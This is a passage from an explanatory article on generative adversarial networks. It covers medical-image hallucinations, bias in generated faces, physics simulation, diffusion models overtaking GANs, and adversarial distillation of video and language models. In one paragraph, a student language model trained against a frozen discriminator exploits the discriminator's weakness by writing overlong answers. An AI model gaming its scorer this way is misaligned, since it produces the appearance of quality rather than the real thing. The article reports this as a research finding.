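Researchers have since developed ways to detect these errors. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) tests one method on a GAN that sharpens CT scans and was trained on data from only six patients. Experts marked hallucinated regions in the GAN's output to tune the method. Another tool, AQuA, checks virtual staining, in which a network predicts how a tissue sample would look after chemical dyeing. *Digital staining facilitates biomedical microscopy* notes that many of these networks are conditional GANs. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* reports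 that AQuA separated acceptable from unacceptable images with 99.8% accuracy, without comparing them to the chemically stained sample. It also flagged realistic images that could have misled a pathologist.

### Do generated scans make good training data?

GANs can also generate new scans from random noise. This is appealing because medical datasets are small, often a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than ImageNet, and privacy rules make real scans hard to share.

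*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, *JMIR AI*, October 2026) reviewed 160 studies of generated scans published between January 2020 and September 2025. Of these studies, 119 (74.4%) used GANs and 28 used diffusion models. Every study measured how the generated scans affected another program, such as one that classifies scans or outlines organs.

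Programs trained only on generated scans usually did worse than those trained on real ones. For segmentation, the *Dice score*, which measures how well two outlines overlap from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), fell by a median of 10.2%. A fall of that size would lower a score of 0.80 to about 0.72. Adding generated scans to real ones gave modest median gains of 4.3% in classification accuracy and 1.2% in the Dice score.

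These figures do not isolate the effect of GANs, because the medians also include diffusion models and other generators. They also weight small and large experiments equally. More than 80% of the studies left out the sample sizes or measures of variation needed for a proper pooled estimate. The review excluded translation from one scan type to another, so it provides no evidence about the failure that Cohen and colleagues described.

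Folguera-Profitós and colleagues judged that only 60 (38%) of the studies they reviewed had a low risk of bias. These ratings are uncertain, because the two reviewers initially agreed on only 55% of them and settled the rest by discussion. In 47 studies, the researchers did not assess the quality of the generated pictures at all, and only 50 studies included any judgement by human readers. The most common automated measure was FID, which relies on a classifier trained on everyday photographs.

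Skandarani, Jodoin and Lalande (2021), in *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis*, tested GANs specifically. They trained several on scans of hearts, retinas and livers, generated 10,000 pictures with each, and used those pictures to train a segmentation network. These are some of its Dice scores on real scans:

| Training pictures | Heart (MRI) | Retina (photographs) | Liver (CT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
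| Real, with rotated, shifted and flipped copies | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| DCGAN only | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Wasserstein GAN only | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| StyleGAN only | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| SPADE only | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Real and StyleGAN | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

(SPADE turns an outline into a picture, so the outline and the picture fit together by design.)

None of the GANs produced pictures as useful as the real ones, even though there were far more generated pictures than real ones. Adding StyleGAN's pictures to the real ones helped about as much as rotating and flipping the real ones, which takes almost no computing. The review by Folguera-Profitós and colleagues compared generated scans with real data alone, so rotating and flipping might also have produced some of the gains it reports.

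Problems with the generated pictures were hard to see. Four heart specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, tried to tell StyleGAN's heart scans from real ones and were right only 60% of the time. FID was also misleading. StyleGAN had a better FID than SPADE on livers (29 against 48) but a much lower Dice score. SPADE had an excellent FID of 1.09 on retinas, but Skandarani and colleagues concluded that it had most likely memorised the 54 training pictures.

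DCGAN's images showed clear signs of mode collapse. In about 1,500 training runs with different settings, most of the GANs never produced meaningful images. Mode collapse and unreliable training, both known problems with GANs, therefore carried over to medical data, although small datasets probably made them worse.

### Faces of engineering professors

When a GAN's output is less varied than its training data, the mix of people shown can also change. For *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) collected 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities, most of them white men. They trained two GANs on the photographs and asked online workers to judge the apparent gender and skin colour of the real and generated faces.

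| Faces | Mostly feminine features | Non-white skin |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20% | 24% |
| DCGAN | 6.67% | 1.33% |

A generator that copied the data's imbalance exactly would have matched the percentages in the first row. DCGAN made the imbalance much worse. The workers also agreed less about DCGAN's feminine and non-white faces, which suggests those faces were of poorer quality. ProGAN, a more advanced design, did not significantly reduce the share of feminine faces, but only 11.33% of its faces had non-white skin.

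The real sample was only 50 photographs, so its percentages are rough. In a larger test, commercial software labelled 5,000 pictures from each source. It classified 16.5% of the real faces as female, compared with 11.8% of DCGAN's and 3.9% of those from AdaGAN, a method designed to reduce mode collapse. Such software makes mistakes, especially on blurry faces, but the change was in the same direction in both tests. Jain and colleagues attribute it to mode collapse, which fits the results, but they did not train the same networks on a balanced set to see whether the loss of variety would then affect everyone equally.

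They also trained a CycleGAN to make celebrities in photos look like engineering professors. It added glasses, but it also lightened darker skin and gave women more masculine features. As in the tumour problem, the network changed individual images to fit the target collection. The evidence is a set of example pictures, without a count of how often these changes occurred.

Signs of the same problem appeared in software that people used. In a test of only six women of colour, Jain and colleagues found that a Snapchat filter lightened the skin of five, but they could only presume that the filter used a GAN. A clearer case was PULSE, a 2020 program for sharpening pixelated faces, which gave non-white people Caucasian features. Jain and colleagues report that follow-up studies traced its bias to the GAN that supplied the faces. *Imagining an Engineer* (2018) had already warned that adding GAN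 pictures to a dataset could amplify its biases.

### A GAN that physicists checked

Particle physicists used GANs much more cautiously. The ATLAS experiment at CERN needs billions of simulated collisions to compare with its measurements. Most of the computing goes into simulating the *calorimeter*, the part of the detector that absorbs particles and measures their energy. Each particle sets off a shower of others, and the standard program, Geant4, follows them step by step. *AtlFast3* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2021) describes a faster simulation in which GANs generate some of these showers directly.

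The physicists trained 300 Wasserstein GANs with gradient penalties, one for each of three particle types in each of 100 detector slices. They knew that the loss was a poor guide to quality and that the last version of a GAN might not be its best. So they saved each GAN 1,000 times during training, compared the total energy of its showers with Geant4's at 15 particle energies, and kept the version that matched most closely.

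They then compared the chosen GANs with a conventional fast simulation and used whichever was better for each kind of particle:

| Particles | Method chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons and photons | Conventional | The GANs got the energies wrong |
| Medium-energy hadrons (such as protons and pions) | GAN | It captured how different parts of a shower vary together |
| High-energy hadrons | Conventional | The GANs spread the energy over too few detector cells |

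They also tested different energies for switching from one method to the other. Switching to the GAN at a lower energy gave too few particles in each *jet* (a narrow spray of particles), and switching at a higher energy gave too many.

The combined simulation usually agreed with Geant4 to within a few percent, but some measures of the structure inside jets differed by up to 20%. It took 32 seconds per collision, compared with 167 for Geant4, and ATLAS was using it to simulate 7 billion collisions. *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024) describes the GAN as still in use, again only in the energy range where it performs best.

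ATLAS physicists could run Geant4 whenever they needed a trusted answer, and they knew which quantities mattered for their measurements. A doctor with a translated scan, however, usually has no real one to compare it with, since a real one would make the translation unnecessary. But medical researchers who use generated scans as training data can test those scans against real ones and simpler methods, as Skandarani and colleagues did.

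### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are fake pictures, videos or recordings of people, and they do harm because they look or sound real. The name comes from a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in 2017. Early face-swap tools were often autoencoders, although people often associate deepfakes with GANs. The autoencoder tools trained one encoder on the faces of two people and a separate decoder for each person. The encoder learned to represent pose and expression, so passing the first person's expression through the second person's decoder put the second person's face on the first person's body. This works without a discriminator, though some later versions added one to make the faces sharper.

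GANs contributed more directly to fake portraits. StyleGAN could produce convincing photographs of people who did not exist, and some users put them on fake social media accounts.

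## Why did diffusion models overtake GANs?

In 2017, GANs made sharp pictures only at fairly low resolution. After several years of engineering, they had the best scores on most image-generation tasks by early 2021. In May of that year, two researchers at OpenAI showed that a diffusion model could beat them.

### Growing the networks

Large images make a GAN's problems worse. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) points out that extra detail makes fakes easier to recognise, which gives the generator less useful gradients. Large images also use so much memory that each batch has to be small.

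The *progressive growing* method starts with pictures of 4 × 4 pixels. It then adds layers to both networks for 8 × 8 pixels, and keeps doubling the width and height until it reaches 1024 × 1024. At first the output is an enlarged version of the smaller picture, and each new layer's share of it rises gradually from 0 to 1. The older layers keep training, but by then they have mostly learned the overall layout and only have to adjust to finer detail.

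Small pictures are also quick to process. A GAN that grew during training processed 6.4 million pictures in 96 hours, while one that worked at full size from the start would have needed about 520 hours. On CIFAR-10 without labels, the method raised the record Inception score from 7.90 to 8.80. It produced 1024 × 1024 faces with either the Wasserstein loss or LSGAN's squared error, so making large pictures did not depend on the choice of loss.

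### StyleGAN

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, redesigned the generator. An ordinary generator receives the noise vector z at its first layer. StyleGAN's first layer always receives the same learned constant. A separate *mapping network* turns z into another vector, w, which controls every later layer through a *style*, a pair of numbers for each feature:

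$$\text{new feature}=y_s\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+y_b.$$

Here x stands for the feature's values across the picture, μ for their average and σ for their standard deviation. The style rescales the values by y_s and shifts them by y_b. Because each layer first removes the old average and spread, a style mainly affects one layer. Styles at low-resolution layers set pose and face shape, and styles at high-resolution layers set colours. A user can therefore combine the pose of one generated face with the colouring of another. Random noise added at every layer determines details such as the exact position of each hair.

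StyleGAN's main result was an FID of 4.40 on a new collection of faces, compared with 8.04 for progressive growing. But more than three quarters of that improvement came before the generator was redesigned. Longer training, better settings, smoother resizing, and a switch from WGAN-GP to the 2014 non-saturating loss with the R1 penalty had already lowered the FID to 5.25 with the old generator.

Later versions fixed particular faults. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which removed blemishes shaped like water droplets. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues dealt with discriminators that memorise small datasets. Their version randomly alters the pictures the discriminator sees and adjusts how strongly it alters them during training. This lowered the record FID on CIFAR-10 from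 5.59 to 2.42.

StyleGAN3, from *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), stopped textures such as hair from sticking to fixed pixel positions while the face moved, and it kept StyleGAN2's image quality. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports an FID of 2.79 for one version on 70,000 faces.

### BigGAN and its collapses

Faces all have roughly the same layout, unlike the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, tackled ImageNet mainly through size, with batches eight times as large as before and two to four times as many weights. At 128 × 128 pixels, BigGAN raised the best Inception score from 52.5 to 166.5 and lowered the best FID from 18.65 to 7.4. (They had set the truncation so that the Inception score would match that of real photographs. Without truncation the scores were 124.5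 and 5.7.)

Both networks already used spectral normalisation, and the smaller versions trained without trouble. The larger ones collapsed:

| Batch size | Network | FID | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Earlier design | 18.65 | Stable for 1,000,000 steps |
| 1,024 | Same width | 14.88 | Stable for 1,000,000 steps |
| 2,048 | Same width | 12.39 | Collapsed after 732,000 |
| 2,048 | 50% wider | 9.54 | Collapsed after about 295,000 |
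| 2,048 | 50% wider, with three refinements | 8.51 | Collapsed after about 165,000 |

When training collapsed, the pictures went from their best to their worst within a few hundred steps. Brock and colleagues looked for warning signs and found that the most informative was the *singular values* of each weight matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. In a few of the generator's layers, usually including the first, the largest singular value (the spectral norm) grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse.

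To test whether growth in the largest singular values caused the collapse, researchers capped those values. The values stopped exploding, but the networks still collapsed, so the growth was a symptom, or at most one cause among several.

Next they constrained the discriminator with the R1 penalty, which Mescheder and colleagues had used to stabilise a smaller ImageNet GAN. At the recommended strength, training no longer collapsed, but the Inception score fell by 45%. Even the weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse lowered it by 20%. Other ways of restraining the discriminator had similar results.

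They also went back to copies of the networks saved 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse, changed one thing and continued:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise either network's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the discriminator's learning rate | Immediate collapse |
| Lower the generator's learning rate | Later collapse, sometimes by over 100,000 steps, but no further improvement |
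| Freeze the generator | The discriminator stays stable |
| Freeze the discriminator | The generator collapses at once |

The last result resembles the two-outcome example, in which a generator trained against a frozen discriminator lost all its variety. A discriminator that falls behind clearly harms training, but giving it extra updates did not fix the instability. Brock and colleagues concluded that the instability came from the interaction between the networks.

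BigGAN set records even though its training collapsed, because Brock and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and used one from before the collapse. They got better images by letting training collapse late in a run than by constraining it enough to prevent collapse. This was a sensible way to produce a good generator, but they could not improve it simply by training it for longer. Its record scores are therefore no evidence that anyone had solved the problem of unstable training.

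However, BigGAN stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps when trained on 292 million photographs from JFT-300M, a Google collection. The discriminator may have had less chance to memorise so many pictures. On ImageNet, the discriminator classified over 98% of the training pictures correctly but did no better than guessing on new photographs. A commenter in the forum discussion *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* estimated that the JFT runs went through the data at most four or five times, and considered both the memorising and the stability unexplained.

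### How a diffusion model learns

The idea of diffusion models dates from 2015, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) turned it into a simple and effective method. The program takes a training picture x₀, chooses a noise level t at random, and draws a random number ε for every pixel. It then mixes the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. A network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and outputs an estimate ε_θ of the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

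$$\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. If ᾱ_t is 0.64 and the random number is −1, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network estimates the noise at −0.7 from the whole noisy picture, the squared error is 0.09, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. An estimate of exactly −1 would have let the program recover the original brightness, since (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

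To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes a little of it. Squared error normally favours blurry averages, so the network's first guess at the finished picture is blurry, but the program takes only a small step towards it. As the noise decreases, fewer finished pictures remain plausible, so the later guesses are sharper.

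Several of the problems with GANs cannot arise in diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to predict noise that the training program added to a picture, so the target doesn't change in response to the network. Because there is no discriminator, training can't cycle as two networks react to each other, and the gradient can't flatten because a discriminator has become too successful. Diffusion models also keep variety more easily. A GAN's generator never receives a training picture, but a diffusion model trains on all of them, so if it cannot remove noise from pictures of fish, every fish picture in the training set adds to its loss. A diffusion model can still be too small or train badly, but these are the ordinary difficulties of training one network.

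Early diffusion models generated images more slowly than GANs because they often needed hundreds of passes or more through a network, while a GAN needs one pass through its generator.

### Diffusion against BigGAN

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suspected that diffusion models lagged behind GANs because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures and because GANs could trade variety for quality, as BigGAN did with truncation. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages.

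They first improved the network, partly by borrowing a component from BigGAN and adding more *attention* layers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other. Then they added *classifier guidance*, which uses a separate classifier trained to recognise categories in noisy pictures. At each step of generation, the program calculates which pixel changes would make the wanted category more probable and shifts the picture that way. A GAN also uses a classifier's gradients, but it uses them to train the generator, whereas guidance leaves both the classifier and the diffusion model's weights unchanged.

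These are the results on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, with precision as a measure of quality and recall as a measure of variety:

| Model | Passes per picture | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 1 | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, no guidance | 250 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, guided | 250 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, guided | 25 | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
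| Diffusion, guidance ten times as strong | 250 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model had a worse FID than BigGAN-deep but more than twice its recall, a measure of variety. Guidance improved quality but lost some of that variety, and very strong guidance brought precision and recall close to BigGAN-deep's. Dhariwal and Nichol found that the diffusion model's samples included single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads, and a tench (a freshwater fish) with nobody holding it, all missing from BigGAN-deep's samples.

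The guided FID deserves some caution, because both guidance and FID use an ImageNet classifier. But guidance doesn't explain the whole result. On photographs of horses, an unguided diffusion model had a better FID than StyleGAN2 (2.57 against 3.84) and took slightly less computation to train. Diffusion models also did much better than BigGAN-deep in the later test that trains a classifier only on generated pictures.

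On ImageNet, the main guided diffusion model, which reached an FID of 4.59, took roughly four to eight times as much computing to train as BigGAN-deep. A version that generated small images and then enlarged them reached 4.93 with no more computing than the lowest estimate for BigGAN-deep. Longer training also reliably helped. The main model's FID fell from 12.21 after 250,000 steps to 4.59 after 1,980,000, and training did not collapse.

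### Explaining the switch

Researchers usually cite the instability of GAN training. *Efficient Diffusion Models for Vision* (2022) credits the popularity of diffusion models to more stable training and better samples. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen, likewise describes them as beating GANs without instability or mode collapse. BigGAN's collapses make this explanation plausible, but its stability on JFT-300M is a reason to doubt that larger GANs are always less stable. The essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, on the writer Gwern's website, calls the claim that diffusion models scale better and more stably "unproven, and false". However, one successful set of runs is too little evidence to establish the opposite, and even the best run's results were still far from matching real photographs.

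The evidence about variety is stronger, because Dhariwal and Nichol measured both kinds of model with the same code. Variety also became more important once people began to describe the pictures they wanted. A GAN that generates only flocks of flamingos can still produce attractive samples, but it can't produce a picture of just one flamingo when someone asks for it.

Such requests can combine almost any subjects, and StyleGAN had done badly even on ImageNet. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) found in *StyleGAN-XL* that the main obstacle was the training method, although many researchers had blamed StyleGAN's design, which suited faces. They used pretrained networks to help the discriminator, returned to progressive growing, and trained a StyleGAN3 generator that set a new record on ImageNet.

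In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) then tested whether a GAN could generate pictures from open-ended text. Making a text-driven StyleGAN2 almost six times larger raised its FID from 29.91 to 34.07, so size alone made it worse. They added attention layers, filters that adapt to the text, and extra losses based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. They also trained the discriminator to reject pictures with the wrong caption. These changes lowered the FID to 13.67, and enlarging the improved model lowered it to 9.18. The final model, GigaGAN, had a billion weights and still used the non-saturating loss from 2014.

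| Model | Type | FID | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaGAN | GAN | 9.09 | 0.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion | 9.62 | 2.9 |
| DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | 10.39 | Not reported |
| Imagen | Diffusion | 7.27 | 9.1 |

GigaGAN also took less computing to train than Stable Diffusion 1.5, the equivalent of 4,783 days on one graphics card compared with 6,250. GigaGAN is good evidence that GANs could learn open-ended image generation, but weaker evidence that they were as good at it as diffusion models. The models had different training data, and Kang and colleagues acknowledged that GigaGAN's pictures were less realistic than DALL·E 2's and followed the text less well, despite GigaGAN's better FID. Scaling up StyleGAN also required care, because adding standard attention layers often made training collapse. Kang and colleagues instead used a version designed to limit how steeply the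 output can change with the input.

Ageing designs and a lack of research effort explain why GANs later lagged behind diffusion models better than they explain the original switch. In 2021, GANs had the more refined networks, and diffusion models overtook them partly by adopting features of those networks. By 2023, GigaGAN was using attention techniques common in diffusion models, and Kang and colleagues wrote that the largest models, datasets and computing resources were going to GANs' competitors. R3GAN, a modernised design from 2025, compared well with diffusion models on some standard tests. Nobody has published a comparison in which both methods received the same effort and data, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the method itself.

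Goodfellow thinks diffusion models overtook GANs because GANs need a second network, which adds complexity that later methods avoided. He told Bauman in 2025 that GANs had played little part in the era of text prompts. His explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that GANs cannot scale. BigGAN and GigaGAN both scaled, but this required keeping two networks in balance, whereas developers could scale a diffusion model by enlarging one network and training it for longer.

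Diffusion models were slower than GANs. Researchers had already trained faster versions of Stable Diffusion that needed only a few steps, but GigaGAN was quicker than the ones Kang and colleagues tested and had a better FID. Its advantage was largest when enlarging pictures. GigaGAN took 0.13 seconds to enlarge a picture from 128 to 1,024 pixels across, with an FID of 1.54, while Stable Diffusion's enlarger took 7.75 seconds and had an FID of 9.39.

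## Where is adversarial training used now, and is it still unstable?

In a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Huang and colleagues tried to refute "a widely-spread claim that GANs are difficult to train". They argued that this reputation had held back research. While developers of diffusion models adopted each new network design, GAN researchers mostly kept a structure resembling DCGAN's from 2015 and added tricks that nobody understood well. With R3GAN, Huang's group tried to show that a GAN could do without those tricks.

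### R3GAN

R3GAN's loss combines relativistic pairing, which removes the barrier between a collapsed generator and the right solution, with the R1 and R2 penalties, which damp the circling. If a(x) is the discriminator's score for a picture, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log(1+e^{\,a(G(z))-a(x)})\big]+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|\nabla a(x)\|^2\big]+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\|\nabla a(G(z))\|^2\big].$$

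The first term is 0.13 if a real picture scores 2 and its paired fake scores 0, and 0.69 if the two scores are equal. The generator is trained to raise the scores of its fakes relative to those of the real pictures.

Huang and colleagues proved that training with this loss converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Either penalty is enough for the proof, but in practice they needed both. They tested four versions of the loss on Stacked MNIST, using a small network without normalisation. The last column shows the KL divergence as an equivalent number of evenly covered modes.

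| Loss | Modes found | KL(model‖data) | Equivalent even modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 | 925 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 | 396 |
| Paired, R1 only | Diverged | – | – |
| Ordinary, R1 only | Diverged | – | – |

With R1 alone, the discriminator's slope at the generated pictures exploded, and changing the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 made no difference. Early in training, the generated pictures are far from the real ones, so a penalty measured only at the real pictures hardly restrains the discriminator at the generated ones, where the generator needs it. The proof does not cover that stage. But the StyleGAN series trained well with the ordinary loss and R1, so the network must matter too.

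They then took StyleGAN2 apart. They removed its mapping network, styles, added noise and other special features, and rebuilt what was left with newer components. Each version had about 25 million weights in each network, and trained until its discriminator had processed five million real pictures of faces:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Special features removed | 12.46 |
| R3GAN's loss added | 11.65 |
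| Modern residual blocks (each adds its output to its input) | 9.95 |
| Convolutions split into groups, which allows wider layers | 7.51 |
| Those convolutions widened again | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for only 0.8 points of the 5.4-point improvement after the model was stripped down, and the new network accounts for the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss made training stable enough to change the network, and the divergence on Stacked MNIST fits that argument. However, the sequence doesn't include the final network trained with StyleGAN2's old loss, so we can't tell from it how much the new network needed the new loss.

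Whether R3GAN trains "without tricks" also depends on what counts as a trick. It needs carefully scaled starting weights, a low learning rate, no momentum and no normalisation layers, and ignoring the last three often made training fail. DCGAN's developers had found batch normalisation essential, but it now "often cripples training".

With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN's scores were very good for a network that makes its pictures in one pass:

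| Pictures | R3GAN's FID | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | StyleGAN2: 3.78 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | EDM, a diffusion model, in 79 passes: 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | StyleGAN2-ADA: 2.42 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | EDM, in 79 passes: 2.23 |

StyleGAN-XL had an even lower FID on ImageNet (1.52), but it used a network pretrained on ImageNet, which can improve FID without improving the pictures. R3GAN's recall on ImageNet was 0.59, better than BigGAN-deep's 0.48 and slightly below the roughly 0.63 that many diffusion models reach.

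These pictures are small, though, and Huang and colleagues did not test ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels or try generating pictures from text. They acknowledge that they have not yet verified that the design scales. R3GAN is good evidence that a GAN can train stably on standard datasets without StyleGAN's tricks, but it doesn't show whether the same loss would keep a much larger network stable. Two other groups soon partly answered that question.

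### Larger GANs built from transformers

Most large image and language models are now transformers, networks that rely on attention layers. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained transformer GANs of four sizes with a loss based on R3GAN's. Diffusion transformers of different sizes can share the same settings, but training often diverged when they enlarged their GAN without changing its settings. They traced the problem to the learning rate. In a wider layer, more weights contribute to each output, so the same learning rate changes the output more at every step. They therefore set the rate in inverse proportion to the width, so that doubling the width halves the rate.

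With this rule, larger models gave consistently better scores. The largest, with 602 million weights, reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels after 60 epochs, while the best one-step diffusion or flow model in Hyun and colleagues' comparison reached 3.43 after 240. Models that used hundreds of passes did better, with FIDs as low as 1.35. Besides the new learning rate, the GAN needed separate training signals for the generator's early layers, which had been doing almost nothing, and a discriminator that also learned to imitate the features of a pretrained vision network.

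In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried an almost unmodified transformer with pairing, R1 and R2, and it diverged. They blame the fact that the adversarial loss doesn't determine which noise inputs should produce which outputs. Suppose the noise is a single number, as likely to be negative as positive, and the data have a left mode and a right mode. The generator can map negative numbers to the left mode and positive ones to the right, or the reverse. Both mappings produce the same distribution and therefore the same loss, so the generator can keep drifting between the many possible mappings.

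Their remedy is an extra term in the generator's loss, which favours the assignment that moves the noise the shortest distance:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac1n\|G(z)-z\|^2\Big].$$

Here n is the number of values in the output, which must match the number in the noise. In the example, the term favours sending negative numbers left. If λ stays high, the term also pulls the generator towards returning the noise unchanged, so Lin and colleagues reduce λ during training. After 20 epochs, the FID was between 172 and 178 without the term, at all three penalty strengths they tried, and about 54 with the term at the best setting. The finished model reached an FID of 2.38 in one pass, and a 112-layer version reached 1.94.

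This shows that R3GAN's loss is not enough to stabilise every network. The extra term didn't solve everything either, and separate learning rates for the two networks didn't help. When training stalled, the researchers went back to an earlier copy of the discriminator, trying a few by hand. They write that their work "does not address the gradient vanishing problem".

### Discriminators inside other systems

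Both of these transformer GANs produce a code of 4,096 numbers, which the decoder of a pretrained autoencoder expands into a picture with 196,608 values. Stable Diffusion also generates a short code first, because removing noise from a code takes much less computing than removing it from a full picture. Robin Rombach and colleagues, who introduced this approach in 2022, trained the autoencoder partly with a discriminator that judges small patches, which keeps the rebuilt pictures sharp. A diffusion model trained without a discriminator can therefore still depend on adversarial training for its decoder.

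Speech synthesis often uses a discriminator for a similar reason. A generator has to produce a whole waveform quickly, and an error averaged over time does not capture everything a listener would notice. *RAF* (2026) applies relativistic pairing with R1 and R2 to this task and adds two losses for stability. One compares the mel spectrograms (the energy at each pitch over time) of the generated and real recordings. The other compares the features that the discriminator computes from them.

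Adversarial training has also become important in *distillation*, which trains a fast student model to do in one or a few passes what a diffusion model does in many. A student that minimises squared error tends to produce blurry results when it has only one pass, so researchers often add a discriminator.

In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied this to video. Shanchuan Lin of ByteDance led both this project and the work on adversarial flow models. The generator and the discriminator each have eight billion weights and start from the same pretrained diffusion model. The discriminator compares the generator's output with real videos instead of videos made by the diffusion model, so the generator can in principle surpass the model it started from. The generator uses the non-saturating loss from 2014.

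The result makes a two-second video of 1280 × 720 pixels in a single pass, which takes two seconds on one H100 graphics card, not counting the decoder. In a user study, people compared it with the original diffusion model running 25 steps. The score below is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost:

| One pass against 25 | Visual fidelity | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Images | +37.2% | −13.1% |
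| Video | +10.4% | −38.5% |

People preferred the adversarially trained model's textures and colours, but its images followed the text less well and more often contained malformed objects and bodies. Lin and colleagues suspect that a single pass gives the generator too little capacity to switch sharply between modes.

Others have extended the method. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a successor that generates one compressed frame per pass for live streaming, and *SeedVR2* (2025) uses adversarial post-training to restore damaged or low-resolution video. *AgentGarten* (2026) adds R3GAN's loss to another distillation method that, on its own, never compares generated videos directly with real ones. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* reports that adversarial post-training also improves models that still generate in many steps.

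For still images, *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) distilled SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, using an adversarial loss as the generator's only objective. The resulting one-step model had an FID of 11.03, better than its many-step teacher's. It matched the best score of a leading rival method after about a ninth of the computing time.

### Teaching one language model to imitate another

The original framework doesn't work for text, because the discriminator's gradient cannot pass back through discrete words. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which doesn't need that gradient. The discriminator scores an answer given its prompt, and it learns to score a teacher model's answers above those of the student model. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones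 more probable.

The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, whose internal probabilities are not public. The students were small open models, which the researchers also trained in the usual way, by fine-tuning them on the teacher's answers. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the results:

| Student | Before | Fine-tuned | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
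| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The teacher scored 51.7. The differences are small, and the largest student's adversarial version wrote much longer answers than its fine-tuned one (an average of 439 tokens against 319). Longer answers may get higher scores from automatic graders. But human judges also preferred the adversarial versions, choosing them more than half the time in nearly every comparison.

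Chi and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator while the student kept learning. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting a weakness in the discriminator and producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Continuing to train the discriminator prevented this, so a changing discriminator, which makes GANs hard to train, is an advantage here.

They report that training stayed stable for thousands of steps, but the whole run had about 2,400, of which roughly 1,600 were adversarial and the rest were warm-up. Later work suggests that stability is still a concern. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to steady the discriminator's scores by changing which student answers it trains on. *SODA* (2026), by contrast, describes ordinary fine-tuning as "simple, stable, and widely adopted".

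### What makes these settings easier?

Most of these systems start from a model that already works, so its output is harder for the discriminator to reject than the random noise the first GANs began with. Chi and colleagues measured the benefit on the seven-billion-weight student. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered its score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. A larger discriminator didn't help, and they concluded that the two networks should be evenly matched.

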